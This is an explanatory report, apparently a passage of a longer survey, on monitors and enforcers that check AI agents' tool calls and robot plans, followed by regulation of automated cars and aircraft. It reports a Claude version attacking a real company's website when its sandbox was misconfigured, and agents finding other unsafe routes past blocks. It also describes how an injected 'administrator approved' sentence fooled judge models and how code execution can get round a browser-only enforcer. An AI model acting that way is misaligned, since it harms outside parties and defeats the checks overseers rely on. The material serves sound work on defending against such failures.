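Blocking a call can also help the agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on 50 simulated airline tasks in which the tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, and in 78% of its failures the database ended up wrong without any error message. Adding four small programs that check each call against the database before it runs raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three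 times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

They then compared the blocked calls with the correct solutions:

| What the program checks | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allows this cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the policy | 42 | 2 |
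| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the 12-point gain. But removing it from a larger set of five checks lowered the success rate by only two points, which doesn't explain a gain that large. Removing any of the other four, including the read-before-change check, raised the rate by three to six points.

The cancellation check was most useful when a customer lied to get a refund. In one such task, the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the check and in at most one of 16 without it, because the check uses the database instead of the customer's claims.

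Extra checks brought no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden calls. GPT-5.2, a stronger though no longer recent model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but the researchers have not repeated that test. If one of their checks crashes, the system lets the call through. This avoids needless blocks, but blocking would be safer for dangerous actions.

### Forecasting a violation several steps ahead

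Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel are both harmless on their own, so a monitor that checks each action separately raises no alarm until the ten minutes are over. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, is designed to forecast the violation.

Their program reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen". It counts how often each combination follows another in about 30 recorded runs of a task. Suppose an agent that has left the stove on goes back in 60% of the recorded steps, stays away but within the limit in 30%, and exceeds the limit in 10%. The chance that it exceeds the limit before going back is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14%, so it has an 86% chance of staying safe on this trip. If the user has set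 a minimum of 90%, the monitor intervenes.

The monitor bases its forecast only on the present facts. If the only fact about time is whether the ten minutes are over, the forecast is the same after one minute away as after nine. Engineers can add a fact such as "away for more than five minutes", but each new fact can double the number of combinations the program has to learn.

The ProbGuard team tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

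| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Make the model reconsider if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe runs, mainly because it lets almost no runs finish. Making the model reconsider keeps the agent much more useful, but one run in seven is still unsafe.

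They also tried the method on Apollo, the open-source driving software. With a minimum of 30%, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation and raised no alarms on safe drives, but in one scenario it warned only a hundredth of a second ahead. With a minimum of 70%, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised an alarm on every safe drive, so these longer warnings are useless.

Thirty runs are too few for the percentages to be reliable. The ProbGuard paper calculates that a formal guarantee would take at least 185 driving runs and 530 household runs. The 90% is therefore best treated as a rough setting for strictness.

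### Proving the plan before acting

An agent that has had a call blocked still needs a way to finish its task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give it a plan that a program has checked in advance. The system works in five steps:

1. A language model translates the company's policy into formal rules, and people correct them. This took a few hours for the airline, which needed 24 rules.
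2. For each request, a language model writes a plan as a short program, with a branch for each possible result.
3. Dafny, an automated proof tool, checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.
4. The agent follows the plan while a monitor checks every call, because the agent may deviate or part of the plan may remain unproved.
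5. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent looks in the plan for another way forward.

In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan leaves this out, so Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tools.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. The results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, were:

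| Tasks | Completed without enforcement | Completed without enforcement or violations | Completed with Soteria, without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Online shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With enforcement, the agent became both safer and more successful on the airline and shop tasks. On the file tasks, it obeyed the rules but completed fewer tasks than it did without enforcement. Enforcement also raised the model fees for an airline task from 32 cents to about 80.

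Soteria's runs contained no violations with any of the models. This is unsurprising because its monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while checking the results.

The monitor seems to have contributed more than the proofs. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, the success rate was 32% with unproved plans and stayed at 32% when the plans were proved. Adding ready-made plans for standard procedures raised it to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. But proofs can cover rules that require an action, which blocking can't enforce. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, an enforcer can block other calls but can't make the agent read the file. Dafny can check that every path through the plan includes that step.

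### Robots that take instructions from a language model

Language models also write plans for robots. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks these plans before the robot carries them out. One part works out what the designer's general safety rules mean in the robot's surroundings, and another revises the proposed plan to follow those rules. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

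A plan can be safe when the robot starts and become unsafe when a person walks into the room. Qin and colleagues' system therefore checks each action beforehand and keeps monitoring while the robot carries it out. It can pause the robot, undo a step or hand over to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, about the same as other methods that check actions beforehand. When conditions changed during an action, robots with the system continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% for robots without monitoring.

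The system detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action. This figure largely reflects the researchers' own settings, which gave the simulated detector a fixed chance of noticing each violation, averaging 60% across the test environments. The experiment therefore shows how much a detector of that quality would help, but not whether a real robot's sensors could match it.

### What an enforcer can and can't guarantee

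In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules an enforcer can guarantee if it must decide before each tool call and can't undo the call afterwards. The enforcer must prevent every violation without interfering with an agent that obeys the rule. Ray first assumes that the enforcer can evaluate every condition in the rule correctly.

Under these assumptions, an enforcer can guarantee a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and the enforcer can store what it needs to recognise that step. "Send nothing after the user withdraws permission" and a daily spending limit for each recipient both meet these conditions. The enforcer cannot guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

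Engineers can often replace such a rule with one that works. For example, they can require the agent's next call after a payment to be the confirmation of that payment. The enforcer can then block every other call until the agent sends the confirmation. The agent may still stop without sending it, but it can't make another payment until it does.

Many rules contain a condition that no program can evaluate exactly, such as "the email contains private information". The enforcer must then rely on a judge, usually another language model, that makes mistakes. Ray shows that for any given judge and share of missed violations, the enforcer must block some minimum share of harmless calls. Adding software around the same judge can't lower that minimum unless the software brings in new information.

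Conformal prediction can set the judge's threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of violations, but the judge may then block everything. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. With a 5% limit on missed violations, every judge blocked everything. This was inevitable because each threshold was set using about half of the malicious instructions, which is fewer than the minimum of 19 examples the method needs for a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

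Such a guarantee also fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. Ray added a short sentence claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of 11 judges, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Recordings of an agent without an enforcer can't show how well the enforcer will work, because the agent reacts to being blocked. Two agents may have identical records, but after a block one of them stops and the other tries a different forbidden action. Ray therefore ran an agent 949 times under each of three conditions, with hidden instructions trying to hijack it:

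| Enforcer | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The lenient enforcer's improvement could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, it prevented 29 attacks, but another 22 succeeded only when it was active.

Some rules can never block anything, like the aircraft rule that never applied because of a misspelt command. Ray also shows that no program can find all such rules in a language that allows counters to go both up and down. A program can find them all if the counters can only go up, as a daily total does, and the language meets a few other conditions.

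### Can a sandbox serve as a digital twin?

For an airline agent, the nearest equivalent of a digital twin is a copy of the booking database that stays up to date with the real one. The enforcer can run a cancellation on the copy first and allow the real call only if just one booking has changed and the refund is correct. A sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out software, is useful for testing an agent before release. But if it contains invented bookings, it is a model rather than a twin, because it has no information about the real customer.

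A database copy can match the original far more closely than a robot's twin matches the robot, because the copy and the original can run the same software. The main risk is that the copy is out of date. For example, if someone else buys the last seat between the preview and the real call, the preview will be wrong. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the real database repeat the check when it makes the change.

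Previews are much less reliable outside the company's own systems, because nobody can copy a customer who may reply angrily to an email, or another company's website that may change tomorrow. Wang and colleagues mention ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls. This can reveal risks, but the results are only guesses. Many effects also can't be undone. A preview can show a person the text and recipients of an email before the agent sends it, but not what the recipients will do with it.

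Engineers can test how far to trust a preview by running the same calls in the copy and in the real system, as the small-car team did with its twin. The most important measure is how often a call passes the preview but then breaks a rule in the real system. Engineers can measure this safely for reversible changes to a database, but not for money transfers to strangers.

A sandbox must also be properly isolated. In security tests earlier in 2026, Claude, Anthropic's language model, was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one version of Claude attacked a real company's website in four runs. When Anthropic later altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. Engineers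 therefore can't rely on the model to notice that a sandbox has failed.

An agent can also get around an enforcer that covers only some of its tools. If the enforcer blocks the web browser but the agent can run code, the agent may reach the same website with a short program. Blocking the network connection itself covers both routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Because a classifier can make mistakes, it works better as an addition to a network block than as a replacement.

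### Harmless steps and open-ended tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that an agent's actions can have effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". Suppose an office agent saves a customer list in a shared folder for a report, then a week later makes the folder public so that a supplier can open a drawing in it. Each step is normal, but together they make the customer list public.

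An enforcer can catch this if it records which files contain customer data and blocks any call that would make them public. Soteria's rules can already track where a value came from, for example to check that a refund amount comes from a reservation the agent has looked up. Tracking becomes harder once the agent summarises the data in its own words. If different agents carry out the two steps, the enforcer needs both agents' traces.

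Even an enforcer that blocks nearly every unsafe action may not make the agent useful. In one study that Dantas and colleagues survey, an enforcer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that this result rests on a single study. Soteria and the airline checks, by contrast, produced gains. Both tell the agent why they blocked a call, which may be part of the reason for the difference, and Soteria also offers an alternative.

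Some researchers consider writing the rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Newer models did much better at translating robot commands into temporal logic, but those commands at least had a definite meaning.

Many requests to an AI agent don't come with rules that a program can check. Engineers can translate an airline's written policy clause by clause, but a user who asks an agent to tidy up an inbox has no policy on which emails matter. "Never delete an important email" is a sensible rule, but no program can check it exactly. Engineers can use cruder rules instead, such as keeping deleted emails for 30 days, capping spending, and asking the user before writing to anyone new. These rules limit the damage, but the agent can follow them all and still do the job badly.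 Asking for approval also takes up the user's attention, and someone who receives 50 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them, just as an operator ignores a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

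## What do regulators and standards require?

Engineers have so far decided for themselves what to monitor and how strictly, though public authorities also have a say for cars and aircraft. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules used far beyond Europe, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, these rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its test tools are credible and demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must also fit a data recorder and keep monitoring its cars after release. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the road vehicles covered, from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries. The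 rules would therefore apply to the robot car from earlier examples, but probably not to the delivery robot on the pavement.

### How the rules become law

The forum adopted two versions of the rules because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, in which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

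Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. It won't bind a country that has objected or given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. UN News had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

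The global technical regulation binds nobody directly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law, and must give written reasons if it finds that it can't. NHTSA is also updating its 2017 voluntary guidance and is taking comments until the end of July 2027. China told the forum's working party that its national rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

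A guidance document will explain how to apply both versions. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft from May, covers safety case structure, the credibility of simulations and reporting thresholds, and adds no obligations. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive their first applications under Regulation 185 about two months before the forum adopts guidance on how to judge them.

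### Arguing that a car is safe enough

The centre of the UN rules is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each. Suppose the claim is that the robot car, driving at 15 metres per second on a wet road, can stop before it hits a stationary vehicle in its lane. That part of the safety case might look like this:

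| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects the vehicle from at least 45 metres away in rain | Track tests and recorded drives |
| It stops within 40.5 metres if the road allows braking at 3 m/s² | Track tests and simulation |
| Wet roads in its area always allow braking at 3 m/s² | Road surveys |

The argument holds only if every claim is true. If braking data from cars in service later show that cars can decelerate at only 2.5 m/s² on wet leaves, the stopping distance grows to 48 metres and the argument fails, although the first two claims are still true. The manufacturer could repair the argument by limiting the car to 14 metres per second in the wet, which reduces the stopping distance to 42 metres.

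Someone in the company has to notice the leaves and have the power to change the speed limit. The safety management system is meant to ensure this through processes for finding, assessing and reducing risks over the vehicle's whole life. Auditors check these processes as well as the car. If an auditor had asked Uber who reviewed the recordings of its test-car operators, and how often, they could have learned before the crash in Tempe that hardly anyone did.

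### Checking the simulator

The UN rules expect evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. The EU already had a detailed procedure for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. It calls the simulator and its models a "virtual toolchain". An annex sets out how to assess one, and the main steps are roughly these:

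1. The manufacturer describes the toolchain, including its assumptions, its known limits and the tests it will replace.
2. It works out how much harm an error in the toolchain could cause and how heavily the approval relies on its results. The more critical a tool is, the more thorough the assessment has to be.
3. It documents the software versions, the origin of the data and the skills of the people who use the tools.
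4. It verifies the toolchain, which means checking that the software solves its own equations correctly. It also measures which inputs affect the result most.
5. It validates the toolchain by comparing its results with physical tests, using measures and an accuracy threshold that suit the purpose.
6. It estimates the uncertainty that remains and adds a safety margin to the simulated results.
7. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the evidence.

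The simulator predicts that the robot car will stop in 21.75 metres from 15 metres per second on a dry road, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². In step 4, engineers might halve the simulator's time step and confirm that the distance hardly changes. They would also find that braking at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 adds 1.7 metres, while another 0.05 seconds of delay adds 0.75 metres, so they should measure the braking most carefully. In step 5, they compare predicted and real stops at several speeds. If the remaining uncertainty is 0.5 m/s² in the braking and 0.05 seconds in the delay, the worst-case stopping distance is 24.2 metres, and the safety case should use that figure instead of 21.75.

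The procedure requires a manufacturer to state what its simulator is for and how much error is acceptable, which many published experiments on the reality gap don't do. The regulation sets no single accuracy threshold, so the manufacturer has to justify its own, and the authority has to judge whether half a metre, say, is close enough. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance has a similar annex, so more authorities will have to make such judgements.

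None of these rules requires a continuously updated digital twin. An authority approves a type of vehicle, so a simulation of that type as designed can be enough. A manufacturer may still use twins to find wear in individual cars once they are on the road.

### Watching one car and watching the fleet

A monitor inside a car can brake before the car breaks a constraint. The manufacturer's monitoring of its fleet works more slowly, but it can find patterns that don't show up in a single car's data. Suppose 1,000 cars each brake hard for no reason once a month, always at the same junction. Each car's data would show what looks like an occasional false alarm, but the fleet's data would show 1,000 events a month in one place, perhaps because of a poster with a life-sized person on it.

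The UN rules explicitly require monitoring of the fleet. They also require some monitoring inside the car, because the car must respond safely to faults and to leaving its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. When it can't continue, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. The manufacturer chooses how to build this. The rules don't prescribe a separate monitor, a simple fallback controller or constraints in a formal language, so a car can comply without the Simplex architecture.

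EU Regulation 2022/1426 distinguishes between in-service monitoring, which collects evidence about safety in the field, and in-service reporting, in which the manufacturer passes such evidence to the authorities. Manufacturers need this evidence because no test programme is long enough to show that the risk is acceptably low. The regulation's original annex gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. By the standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this level takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need almost seven years to accumulate those hours.

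Reporting rules also have gaps. *ADS* (2026), from the standards body SAE, points out that a manufacturer must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but that this reporting item doesn't cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place. If the robot car stops just behind a bend and a lorry narrowly misses it, the stop counts as a success under that item. The rules also don't define an unsafe stopping place.

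Governments are already discussing how to fix the rules. In papers from October 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Britain complains that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. The European Commission proposes measurable criteria for reportable events, a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and a clear process for using findings from the field to trigger a review of the approval.

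The Commission also wants manufacturers to track leading indicators, such as near misses, instead of waiting for crashes. It tested two indicators on US recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive 88.3% of the time. Judged by the time to collision, it did so 83.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These indicators are accurate enough to compare months or software versions across a fleet, but too weak to trigger an alarm about a single drive, because most such alarms would be false.

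### What the recorder keeps

After a crash, investigators depend on the car's data recorder, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. The recorder logs when the driving system was in control, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or severe fault. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* adds to this list exits from the operational design domain, and detailed data about the car's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows the manufacturer to store the data on or off the vehicle, but requires that the data be retrievable through a publicly available standard.

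This lets investigators run a monitor on the trace afterwards. For a collision, the detailed data might show whether the car kept its stopping distance. A near miss that triggers no recording may leave only a few timestamps, which can't show how close the car came to a pedestrian. To find such cases, the manufacturer needs richer data of its own.

### Aircraft

The aviation standard ASTM F3269, published by ASTM International, sets out how to keep an aircraft safe when it contains a function too complex for ordinary certification methods, such as a neural network. Like the Simplex architecture and Auto GCAS, it relies on a monitor that can trigger a switch from the complex function to a recovery function, which serves as the fallback controller.

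The standard sets requirements for the parts around the complex function and requires no proof of the function itself. Engineers must identify the hazards the complex function could cause and set bounds that prevent them. They must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function with care proportionate to those hazards, and check that the monitor's inputs are trustworthy. They must also show that the switch happens early enough for the recovery to work. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer can propose using it to show an aviation authority that an aircraft meets the law.

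The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that act without human oversight. The paper, which isn't binding, calls for monitoring whether a system's inputs and outputs stay within their specified limits, and for recording data to support continuous safety assessment in service. In November 2025, EASA took a first step towards formal rules by opening a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These also cover only assistance and teamwork, so a fully autonomous aircraft would need further rules.

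### Flexible arguments or fixed tests?

The forum deliberately chose flexible rules for cars. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

An older UN rule shows the alternative. The original version of Regulation 157, for cars that keep themselves in their lane, requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it, if the time to collision at that moment is more than

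v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the familiar stopping calculation, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the car is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule also requires the other vehicle's sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Anyone with a test track can stage a cut-in at 12 metres, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict.

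Such a test covers only some situations. A manufacturer can tune its car to pass the published cut-in test, but the car may still fail when a motorcycle cuts in during fog. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why the car can cope with the situations it is likely to meet. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes the change as a move to a more flexible model based on outcomes. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, also welcomes requirements based on performance rather than prescription. This only partly supports flexibility, because the cut-in test is itself a performance requirement with a numerical limit.

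The main objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and proposes many of the thresholds. Two authorities could also reach different conclusions about the same case. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient one and sell the car in other countries that apply the regulation. The guidance document is partly meant to prevent this by getting authorities to interpret the rules the same way, but it can't require them to. Fixed tests would probably work best as a minimum that every car must pass, with the safety case covering everything else.

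Cars in which a single neural network does all the driving, from camera image to steering command, make the choice harder. Japan has proposed considering special requirements for them because it is hard to tell why such a network made a decision. A cut-in test works on these cars as on any other, but for a safety case, the network's behaviour is hard to break into smaller claims about detection and planning. The network may not produce a list of objects for a monitor to check, in which case the monitor would need its own sensors to measure the gap ahead.
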